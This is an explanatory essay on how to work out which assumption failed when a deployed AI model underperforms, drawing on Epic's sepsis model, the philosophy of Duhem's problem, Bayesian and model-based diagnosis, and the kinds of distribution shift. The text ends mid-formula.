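# Deciding which assumption to revise when a deployed AI system's predictions fail

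## What counts as a failed prediction, and what a prediction assumes

An AI system makes a prediction when it turns information about a case into an output that events or a later check can show to be right or wrong. The output may be a patient's risk of illness, the path of a pedestrian or the answer to a customer's question. Relying on such a system involves assumptions about its training data, what the training encouraged it to do, the tests it passed, and the software and people around it. When its predictions fail, the failure alone rarely shows which of these assumptions to revise.

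Hospitals have faced this problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis. The model turns a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100, and a high enough score sets off an alert. It recalculated the score every 15 minutes in the hospitals that Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. University of Michigan researchers compared the scores with their own hospital's records and found that the model had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic has since released a second version, but more than 100 health care organisations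 still ran the original in August 2025.

Several things might have been wrong. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Patients in Michigan a few years later may have differed from those patients. The old records may have marked the wrong people as having sepsis. Epic's own tests may have overstated the model's accuracy. A blood result may have reached the software too late, or the alert threshold may have been too high. It's also possible that nothing had gone wrong, because a model working as its developers expected would still miss many patients.

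### How developers train and score a model

Developers start from training data, a collection of past cases. Each case has inputs, such as laboratory results and drug orders, and a label, the recorded answer the model should learn to give (here, sepsis or no sepsis). Developers also need a loss, which the textbook chapter *Supervised Learning Foundations* from artint.info defines as a measure of how close a prediction is to the actual value. A common loss for probabilities is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gave a patient a 20% risk and the patient developed sepsis, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61; if the patient stayed well, it is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until the average loss over the training data is small. Training a language model begins the same way, with the next word (or piece of a word)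 in a text as the label.

When a goal has no recorded right answer, developers train the system to earn more reward, a single number for how desirable an action or result is. Chatbots learn much of their manner this way. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this reward "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable label, reward or score used in place of the thing that matters.

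A model can do well on its training data by memorising them, so developers set some cases aside as a held-out test set and score the model on those. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on, in which developers can use the training set however they like and then rank the models by their scores on the test set.

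Two of the scores, calibration and AUROC, matter throughout what follows. Calibration is agreement between forecast and observed frequencies. The probabilities a model gave to a group of patients should add up to the number who fell ill. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two patients with sepsis score 30 and 10, and three without it score 20, 8 and 5, there are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and a patient without it. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

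A model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would make the forecasts absurd but leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. In their worked example, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant had an AUROC of 0.91 on new patients, yet 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the hospital's average rate is well calibrated overall but can't rank patients.

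### Wrong outputs, performance shortfalls and chance

"Prediction failure" can mean a wrong output about a single case, such as a missing alert for a patient who has sepsis or a chatbot's description of a refund that the airline does not offer. It can also mean a performance shortfall, where the system does worse over many cases than its developers forecast. For example, Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reported a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

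Wrong outputs and shortfalls can occur independently. If a hospital sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis patients, the setting Wong and colleagues used to compare hospitals, the other 40% get no alert even when the system performs as predicted. Those missed cases are wrong outputs, but there is no shortfall. Conversely, a model may assign a 10% risk to a large group of patients of whom 20% fall ill. That is a shortfall if its developers promised calibrated risks, but no single patient's outcome contradicts the model's output.

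A single outcome cannot refute a forecast strictly between 0 and 100%. An event forecast at 20% may happen without refuting the forecast, since one in five such events should happen. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibrated forecasts give the number of events to expect in a group but don't identify which ones will happen. Forecasts therefore have to be tested over groups. If two forecasters repeatedly give different probabilities for the same events, they cannot both be right, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) observes that data can show that at least one is wrong once there are many such disagreements. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration over a long series as a minimal "sanity check" whose failure a forecaster cannot dismiss.

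How many misses are too many? Take ten patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk each. Two cases of sepsis are the expected number. If the patients fall ill independently of one another, the probability of exactly j cases among n patients is

C(n, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j patients out of n. Adding the terms from three to ten gives a 32% chance of three or more cases, so three cases out of ten are very weak evidence against the model. Five or more would come up about 3% of the time, which most researchers would take seriously. Group size matters as much as the rate. Hold the observed rate at 30% and enlarge the group: 15 or more cases among 50 patients has a chance of 6%, and 30 or more among 100 has a chance of about 1%.

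A run of misses can be weaker evidence against a system than it looks. If each prediction has a 20% chance of missing, the chance of missing on three particular patients in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But a run of three misses turns up somewhere in a sequence of 100 such patients nearly half the time. The 0.8% figure applies only if someone named those three patients in advance.

Small samples can also hide a real fault. Höltgen gives an upper bound on how often this happens. If a model's forecasts are off by 20 percentage points on average over a whole population, at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 5 points. With 500 cases, the share falls to at most about 0.4%. A pilot with a few dozen patients is much more likely to miss such a fault.

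Chance error is the gap between forecasts and outcomes that would arise even if every assumption behind the forecasts were true. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes a similar distinction. He calls uncertainties statistical if they have a known distribution and systematic otherwise, as when they come from skewed data or a badly fitting model. He adds that every estimate of error rests on assumptions. The calculation above for ten patients assumed that their illnesses were independent, but an infection spreading through one ward would make clusters of cases far more common than the formula predicts.

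### Four families of assumption

Once chance is out of the running, some assumption behind the prediction is at fault. These assumptions fall into four rough families.

Data assumptions hold that the cases a model is used on resemble the cases it was trained on. The sepsis model's predictions assumed that patients elsewhere resembled those at the three health systems whose data Epic used to train it. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

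An objective assumption is that the label, loss or reward is a good proxy for the goal. Chatbot developers who train on people's preferences assume that the preferred answer is the more useful one. But people tend to prefer longer answers, and Lambert lists length bias among the known problems with this method.

Evaluation assumptions are about how a system is tested. A sepsis model produces a new score every few minutes, so a tester has to decide whether to judge it once per hospital stay or at every score. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, Wong and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 when judged once per stay and 0.76 when judged at every score. Anyone who quotes the higher figure assumes that staff will use the system in a way that makes the whole stay the right unit.

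The remaining family covers the assumption that each component of a deployed system does its job. Components are the system's separable parts: a part of the model, the software that serves it, its prompt, another AI agent or a human helper. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a language model that answers questions about regulations from a searchable store of documents. If nobody has updated the store, the answers are out of date, and retraining the model would not help.

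Other authors classify the sources of error differently. Scorzato lists errors from measurements and labels, the form of the model, later approximations and the fitting of parameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the definition of the problem, the algorithm, its implementation and the evaluation protocol, and warns that the same symptom may come from any of them. In the fourfold scheme, a model that is too simple for its task or badly fitted would count as a faulty component.

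The categories in any scheme for classifying faults overlap, mainly because of labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, so some labels were probably false, which is a data error. Training on these labels also pushed the model towards predicting what clinicians had already recognised, which is a wrong objective. If the held-out cases are labelled the same way, a model scores well for anticipating clinicians, so the test is also wrong and would hide the other two faults. Wong and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as an input made matters worse, which is plausible because an order for antibiotics was also one of the signs used to date the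 onset.

A developer who finds such a label has to replace it in both the training data and the test set, and retrain the model. Correcting only the training labels could make the model look worse, because it would be trained to predict sepsis but tested against labels that still recorded clinicians' reactions. Whether Epic made an error is also open to dispute. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan evaluation, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of onset.

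### From a test score to a claim about use

A performance shortfall presupposes a forecast of performance, and developers usually get that forecast from a test score. The step from one to the other is longer than it looks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from the theory of psychological testing to spell it out. They write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured score of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions and I is the conclusion somebody wants to draw. The score and the assumptions together imply the conclusion. The score alone implies very little beyond itself.

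Even the most modest conclusion from a test requires assumptions. A test measures the empirical error, the average loss over the cases in the test set. Developers want to know the expected error, the average loss over all the cases the same source could supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the empirical error: the test data are independent of the model, so nobody has trained or tuned it on them; the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution; and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. For the sepsis model, meeting all three conditions would support a claim about more patients from the same health systems in the same years, with the same kind of label.

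Developers who claim that their sepsis model will work at a hospital in another state must assume that its performance carries over to other populations. If they claim that it predicts sepsis itself, they must also assume that the label describes the illness and that the metric reflects good prediction of it. Each assumption needs its own evidence. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which uses data from the population that supplied the training cases, from external validation, which uses data on people from another place, period or setting. Good results in internal validation don't establish that the model will work at other hospitals.

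A model's test score can overstate how well it will do on new data, as happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the main benchmark for image recognition. Researchers later built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. People could therefore rely on the old scores to choose between two models, but not to forecast how often either would err, even on pictures collected in nearly the same way.

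A decision to use a system has to meet further conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the rule for acting on the scores reflect the benefits and drawbacks of the action, treat relevant groups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. On the first condition, Van Calster and colleagues say that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. In their ovarian tumour example, doctors who recommend advanced surgery once the risk of malignancy reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a malignant tumour justified. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a medical judgement, and a ranking measure such as AUROC doesn't take it into account.

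If the developers measured the score correctly but the claim about use turns out false after deployment, the formula implies that something in A is false. But A combines several assumptions, about how similar the patients are, what the label means, which metric to use and how staff behave.

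## Why a failure alone does not show which assumption is false

Philosophers know the difficulty of choosing among several suspect assumptions as Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who set it out in the early twentieth century. Take a hypothesis H and a prediction O. The auxiliary assumptions A1 to An are the further assumptions that someone needs to get from H to O. If

(H ∧ A1 ∧ … ∧ An) → O

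and O turns out false, then at least one of H, A1, …, An is false. Nothing more follows. Ten assumptions can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only one of them, the combination in which all ten are true. In a passage that Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) quote in *Duhem's problem revisited*, Duhem wrote that "the experiment does not designate which one ought to be changed".

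For a sepsis model, H would be the core assumption that patients' records contain a sign of sepsis before doctors recognise the illness. The auxiliaries would include the assumptions that the labels mark the onset of sepsis correctly, that new patients resemble the earlier ones and that blood results reach the software in time. If all of these hold, the model should perform about as well as its developers forecast. If it performs worse, the developers may only have to relabel their cases, or the records may not contain an early sign of sepsis.

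A prediction can fail because the theory is false or because an auxiliary assumption is. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, compares Uranus and Mercury, neither of which moved as astronomers expected from Newton's theory of gravity. For Uranus, Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets. They proposed an eighth, and observers found Neptune. Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's motion, but Vulcan does not exist. In this case Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit. According to Sober, the anomalous data and their relation to Newton's theory did not indicate how either case would end.

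Duhem was writing about physics. The American logician Willard Van Orman Quine made a stronger claim about all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He argued that a person can keep any belief, whatever they observe, by changing enough of their other beliefs.

Probabilistic predictions raise the same problem. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) discusses a Dutch nurse who received a life sentence in 2003 and was acquitted in 2010. She had been on duty at an unusual number of resuscitations, and a statistician for the prosecution put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 342 million. But the calculation also assumed that resuscitations were as likely on day shifts as on night shifts, although more patients die at night. The tiny probability therefore counted against the combination of chance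 and the other assumptions. Meester and colleagues argue that a failed prediction supports a conclusion about the hypothesis itself only if there is independent evidence for the auxiliary assumptions.

Dietrich and Honenberger distinguish two problems named after Duhem. In the logical problem, a scientist knows only that the assumptions together imply a prediction and that the prediction failed. All the assumptions then have equal standing, and the problem has no solution. In the epistemic problem, the scientist also knows something about the individual assumptions, such as how well earlier tests support them, and a solution is often possible. Dietrich and Honenberger review six approaches to Duhem's problem and find that philosophers who solve it do so by adding information. The quality of an answer therefore depends on the quality of the added information. Duhem appealed to scientists'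 "good sense", which Dietrich and Honenberger reject as too vague to guide anyone.

### Weighing the suspects by probability

*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) develops a method Dorling published in 1979. The investigator assigns each assumption a prior probability, which is its probability before the failure, and estimates how probable the failure would be under each combination of true and false assumptions. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability of each assumption after the failure.

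Suppose a system that predicts sepsis performs worse than expected at a new hospital. Let T be the core assumption that records hold an early sign of sepsis, and let A be the auxiliary assumption that the labels mark onset correctly. The prior probability of T is 0.9, and that of A is 0.6. T and A are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. The probability of the failure is 0.01 if both assumptions hold and 0.5 otherwise.

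| Combination | Prior | Chance of failure | Product | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.0054 | 0.023 |
| T true, A false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.765 |
| T false, A true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.127 |
| T false, A false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.085 |

The four products add up to 0.2354, the overall probability of the failure. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. T is true in the top two rows, so its probability is now 0.023 + 0.765, or about 0.79. A is true in the first and third rows, so its probability is 0.023 + 0.127, or about 0.15. The developers should look at the labels first, but the chance that their core assumption is false has also roughly doubled, from 10% to 21%.

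Odds make the pattern easier to see. The prior odds on T are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. If a failure were impossible with both assumptions true and equally likely in the other three cases, Dorling's formula would multiply those odds by the probability that A is false: 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, which is a probability of 0.78. The more the developers trust their labels, the smaller that multiplier and the harder the failure hits the core assumption. Other priors, with the chances of failure unchanged, move the blame a long way:

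| T before | A before | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

According to Dietrich and Honenberger, the philosopher Michael Strevens concluded from calculations like these that a hypothesis should be tested with the most probable auxiliary assumptions available. Developers who test a core assumption using labels they only half believe will learn mostly about the labels.

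The chances of failure matter as well as the priors. If the priors are again 0.9 and 0.6, but wrong labels on their own would cause a shortfall only 10% of the time, T falls to 0.45 and A to 0.39, so the two assumptions are almost equally likely to be false. If instead a shortfall is 95% likely whenever the records hold no early sign, which seems more realistic than 50%, T falls to 0.66 and A to 0.22.

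Dorling came to think that these conditional probabilities mattered more than the priors. His main example is the moon, which nineteenth-century astronomers knew was speeding up slightly. Laplace had derived the effect from Newton's theory, but Adams found a mistake in the derivation, and the observation then conflicted with the theory. The prediction also depended on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. With the same priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, Dorling calculates that the probability of the theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls to about 0.003. Even if the auxiliary starts at 0.99, its probability falls to 0.165, while the theory's falls only to 0.75.

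The failure lowered the probability of Newton's theory so little because its rivals did no better at predicting the effect. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of them, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would have led anyone to expect it. Developers of a sepsis model can't count on the rivals doing so badly. The obvious rival to the assumption that the records hold an early sign is that they hold none, and if they hold none, a shortfall is to be expected. This is why priors of 0.9 and 0.99 leave T at 0.21 in the table, compared with 0.75 for Newton's theory.

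The starting probabilities are guesses. Dorling used his best guess at what astronomers of the time believed and checked that the result held under other guesses. The sepsis result changes under other guesses. An engineer who gives the assumption about the labels a probability of 0.6 and a colleague who gives it 0.99 can agree on everything else, see the same failure and blame different assumptions. Independence is also a guess, since careless record-keeping could make both the early signs and the labels unreliable.

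Mayo recounts in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that other Bayesians adopted Dorling's strategy as their answer to Duhem's problem. In Dietrich and Honenberger's summary, she objects that the probability of an observation if the theory is false depends on which alternative theories people count, and with some ingenuity they can lengthen or shorten that list at will. Sober objects to treating the probabilities as personal degrees of belief. A calculation from one person's beliefs gives other people no reason to blame the same assumption.

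Sober's alternative uses only likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation under each combination of assumptions, and only where someone can measure them. In his example, a company tries its tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't, and 997 of the first group and 2 of the second test positive. For a second company's test, the numbers are 990 and 5. A patient then tests positive, and nobody knows which company's test the clinic used. With the first company's test, this result is about 500 times as probable if the patient has tuberculosis as if they don't. With the second company's test, it is 198 times as probable. But whether or not the patient has tuberculosis, the result is at most 2.5 times as probable with one company's test as with the other's. One observation can therefore be strong evidence about a hypothesis and only weak evidence about an auxiliary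 assumption, and showing this requires no priors.

The example works because the alternatives are few and definite, and Sober accepts that they often aren't. "The labels are wrong" could mean that they are an hour late, a day late or wrong for a tenth of patients, and each fault has its own chance of causing a shortfall. To get a single likelihood for "the labels are wrong", a developer has to weight these possibilities, and the weights are again priors. The likelihood of one specific fault is easier to measure. A developer could take data known to contain an early sign, move every label six hours later, retrain the model many times and count how often the shortfall occurs.

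### Reasoning from which parts were in use

Engineers who repair circuits have long narrowed down which parts might be faulty by comparing observations that depend on different parts. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) gave this method a general theory. The method, called model-based diagnosis, requires a list of components, a description of how each behaves when it works, and some observations.

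De Kleer and Williams give the example of a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. With the inputs they chose, every multiplier should output 6. Adder 1 sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 sums the outputs of multipliers 2 and 3, so both adders should output 12. But adder 1 outputs 10. Given this output, adder 1, multiplier 1 and multiplier 2 cannot all be working. A set of components that cannot all be working given the observations is called a conflict set.

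The correct output from adder 2 gives another conflict set. If adder 1 and multiplier 1 both work, multiplier 2 must have put out 4 to make a total of 10. If adder 2 and multiplier 3 also work, adder 2 would have added 4 and 6 and put out 10. It put out 12, so adder 1, adder 2, multiplier 1 and multiplier 3 cannot all be working.

A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict set, which makes it a hitting set. Reiter defines a diagnosis as minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary component, and proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. The circuit has four: adder 1 alone, multiplier 1 alone, multiplier 2 with adder 2, and multiplier 2 with multiplier 3. De Kleer and Williams would next measure the output of multiplier 1 to distinguish between the two single-fault diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's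 procedure for computing diagnoses could miss some, and corrected it.

De Kleer and Williams allow components to be processes or steps in an inference as well as physical parts, so the method can be applied to assumptions. For example, three assumptions about a sepsis model are that new patients resemble the training patients (data), that the training labels mark onset correctly (label) and that the live software delivers complete inputs on time (serving). The developers run two tests, and in both, doctors read the charts to decide who had sepsis and when.

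In one test, the developers run the model on stored records from a new hospital, without the live software. It does worse than forecast, which gives the conflict set {data, label}. In the other, they run the live system at a hospital that supplied the training data and whose patients have not changed. It again does worse than forecast, which gives the conflict set {label, serving}. A label fault alone could explain both results. Without one, it would take both a data fault, to explain the result on stored records, and a serving fault, to explain the result at the old hospital. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {label} and {data, serving}.

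A diagnosis with two false assumptions can be more probable than a diagnosis with one. If each of the three assumptions has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the prior probability of a label fault alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The prior probability of both data and serving faults, with sound labels, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the label fault alone is nine times as probable. But if a label fault has a 1% chance and the other two have 30% each, the probabilities become 0.0049 and 0.0891, and the double fault is about 18 times as probable. De Kleer and Williams use such failure probabilities to rank the diagnoses and choose the next measurement. Engineers can estimate these probabilities for a mass-produced part by counting failures, but developers rarely have a comparable record for their assumptions.

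Circuits are also easier to reason about because a working multiplier given 3 and 2 always outputs 6, whereas a working sepsis model can have a bad month by chance. If the poor result on the stored records was due to chance, {data, label} was never a conflict set, and the true answer may be a serving fault alone, which the method had excluded. De Kleer and Williams also assume that a component's behaviour does not change over time, which rules out intermittent faults, such as blood results that arrive late only on busy nights. When troubleshooting, they assume that the design is correct and that any discrepancy comes from a broken part, but when a deployed AI system fails, the design itself may be wrong.

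The method's main limitation is that it can only identify a false assumption that is already on the list. Dietrich and Honenberger retell a case from early genetics in which the false assumption was not listed. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported on crosses between yellow mice that each carried one factor for yellow fur and one for another colour. Mendel's theory implied three yellow offspring for every one of another colour. Cuénot got about 2.55 to one, and could not breed any mice with two yellow factors. He and Thomas Hunt Morgan each proposed changing a stated part of the theory.

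William Castle and Clarence Little instead questioned an assumption that nobody had written down, that all the offspring were equally likely to survive. They proposed that embryos with two yellow factors died. Those embryos should make up a quarter of the total, so their deaths would leave two yellow mice for every one of another colour, and would also explain why the litters were small. The four families of assumption (data, objective, evaluation and components) can help a developer list more assumptions, but can't guarantee that the list is complete.

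### Testing the auxiliaries separately

A developer who suspects the labels can also check them. In the sepsis example, the failure left the probability of the core assumption, T, at 0.79 and that of the auxiliary, A, at 0.15. Suppose doctors reread the training cases and settle whether the labels are correct. If they are, only the two rows of the table with A true remain, and the probability of T falls to 0.0054 ÷ (0.0054 + 0.03), or about 0.15, a much larger drop than the failure caused. If the labels are wrong, the other two rows remain, and the probability of T returns to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.02), or 0.90.

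The Higgs boson was the last particle to be observed of those in the Standard Model, physicists' theory of elementary particles. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could detect it at any mass that earlier experiments had not ruled out. Most of the physicists whom Mättig and Stöltzner surveyed for *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) therefore regarded the search as decisive whatever the result. Failure to find the particle would eventually have refuted the Standard Model, although in principle someone could still have blamed the detectors or the analysis.

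Mättig and Stöltzner explain why physicists at the collider mostly could not rescue a theory by replacing one of its auxiliary assumptions. If a theory and its auxiliaries together imply something that the detectors don't show, a defender can reject an auxiliary instead of the theory. But physicists had already tested the auxiliaries under many conditions unrelated to the dispute, some before the collider was built and others on site by measuring the same thing in more than one way. They also had to check each auxiliary's margin of error, because an underestimated error can make a sound theory look refuted. A rival theory may still have a very small probability, and physicists use an agreed threshold to decide when to stop considering it. In July 2012, the teams at two separate detectors each reported a signal that met the threshold for a discovery.

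Sober describes how Galileo similarly tested his telescope by pointing it at the flags of approaching ships and at inscriptions on distant buildings, where he could check by other means whether he had read them correctly. When he then saw moons around Jupiter, he had reason to believe they existed and little reason to doubt the telescope.

Hospitals and AI developers seldom start with as much independent evidence as particle physicists, who had decades of earlier experiments and could test their equipment on known particles. Mättig and Stöltzner can set aside faulty cables and switches as uninteresting errors, but the equivalent fault in a hospital, such as a data feed that drops some blood results, is a plausible cause of the failure that somebody has to check.

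Each check also depends on auxiliary assumptions. Doctors who reread charts need a definition of onset, which Epic and its Michigan critics disagreed about. Dietrich and Honenberger note that even confirming that a failure is repeatable raises Duhem's problem again. The regress can stop at a check whose assumptions are better supported than the assumption in question and don't include it. Scoring a model on held-out cases with the same faulty labels doesn't meet that condition. Galileo's check did, because reading a ship's flag through his telescope assumed nothing about Jupiter, though he had to assume that the telescope worked as well over a far greater distance.

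A check on a suspected assumption must also be able to show that the assumption did not cause the failure. Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would very probably have failed the test if it were false, and Dietrich and Honenberger report that she would accept a change to an auxiliary assumption only after such a test. If reviewers read 500 charts to see whether any onset times are wrong, they will almost certainly find some, whether or not the labels caused the shortfall. In a more severe test, the reviewers would first estimate how much label error it takes to produce a shortfall of the observed size, then measure whether the labels contain that much.

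## Data assumptions: whether the world has changed since training

Developers can compare the cases they trained a model on with the cases it is used on now. They will nearly always find some distribution shift, because hospitals admit different patients from year to year and companies gain and lose customers. Finding a shift doesn't show that it caused the failure, so developers also need to know how much of the lost performance it accounts for. They need to know what kind of shift it is too, because each kind needs a different fix.

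### Four kinds of change and their repairs

X is a case's inputs and Y is its outcome. P(X) is how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is given those inputs.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital opens a cancer ward. Its sepsis model is now used on many more cancer patients, and if it was always worse at predicting sepsis in them, its average performance falls even though no patient's risk has changed. The usual repair is reweighting, which means retraining the model with more weight on the kinds of training cases that have become more common. If cancer patients made up 5% of the training cases and now make up 15% of patients, each cancer case would count three times. Reweighting can't help with patients unlike anyone in the training data, so the developers need new records for them.

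Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each outcome, while the typical inputs for each outcome stay the same. An infection might double the share of patients who develop sepsis, from 5% to 10%, without making those patients look any different. The model would still rank patients as well as before, but its probabilities would be too low. Developers can recalibrate the model by multiplying each patient's odds by (10/90) ÷ (5/95), or about 2.1, so a patient with a 20% risk (odds of 0.25) now has odds of 0.53 and a risk of 35%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a tool that distinguishes label shift from covariate shift, and from a mixture of the two, in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

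Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, found an example in medical records from before and after the spread of the Omicron coronavirus variant. Respiratory failure became less strongly associated with hospitalisation for COVID-19, so a model that had learned the old association would misestimate some patients' risk. Reweighting old cases would not teach the model the new association. Developers need new labels, or an additional input that accounts for the change. Label shift is strictly a special case of concept shift, because it also changes P(Y | X). ItIncreased the risk of the patient above from 20% to 35%, for example, but developers can correct it with one multiplication.

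Inputs can also change because software records them differently. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will leave. People who listen less are more likely to leave, so a real fall in listening means more departures. But recorded listening also falls if a join fails, which happens when the software cannot match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros. Those users are no more likely to leave than before. Because many people with a recorded zero are now active listeners, the relation between recorded listening and leaving has changed, so the fault looks like concept shift. The developers should fix the join rather than retrain the model, because retraining would fit it to broken records.

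Mistaking one kind of change for another can produce larger errors than ignoring the change. Leest and colleagues estimated the streaming model's current F1 score without current labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departures the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) They tried reweighting, which assumes that the population has changed, and optimal transport, which here matches new records to old ones and so assumes that only the recording has changed. When listeners' behaviour had changed, reweighting was off by 0.01 on average and optimal transport by 0.41. When a join had failed, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. When both had happened, they were 0.11 and 0.36, while assuming that F1 was unchanged would have given an error of only 0.06.

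### Dividing a loss between two changes

Several changes often happen together, and then the share of the loss that belongs to each depends on how one counts. Take a model that meets two types of case. In training, 80% of cases are type A, on which it errs 5% of the time, and 20% are type B, on which it errs 20% of the time. In use, the split is 50/50, and the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for type B, raising the error there to 30%. The overall error rate under each combination is:

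| Mix of cases | Type B error 20% | Type B error 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 8% | 10% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 12.5% | 17.5% |

The error rate has risen by 9.5 points, from 8% to 17.5%. If the mix changes first, the rate rises to 12.5% and then to 17.5%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points and the changed relation for 5. If the relation changes first, the rate rises to 10% and then to 17.5%, so the mix accounts for 7.5 points and the relation for 2.

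The two answers differ over the 3 points that arise only when both changes occur. These points come from the extra 30% of cases that are type B, each of which has an extra 10% chance of error. They go to whichever change is counted last. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages over the possible orders and assigns 6 points to the mix and 3.5 to the relation.

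Some diagnostic procedures fix the order in advance. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) concerns credit-risk models. KS measures how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The framework tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the deterioration, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to degradation of the model, which it equates with concept shift. In the two-type example, that order would attribute 5 points to the changed relation, while the opposite order would attribute 2.

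A developer choosing a repair needs a different calculation, which starts from present conditions. Bringing the type B error back to 20% with today's mix would lower the overall error rate from 17.5% to 12.5%, a gain of 5 points. Restoring the old mix while type B error stays at 30% would gain 7.5 points. These gains add up to 12.5 points, more than the whole loss, because both include the 3 points of error that occur only when both changes are present.

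### Comparing only the cases that both settings share

In the example, both types of case occur in training and in use. In real data some inputs occur in only one of the two, and nobody can observe how the old relation would have treated a case that never arose. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the old and new relations only on inputs common to both settings. Their method is DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. If p(x) is how common the inputs x are in training and q(x) how common they are in use, DISDE defines a shared distribution s(x) as

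s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)),

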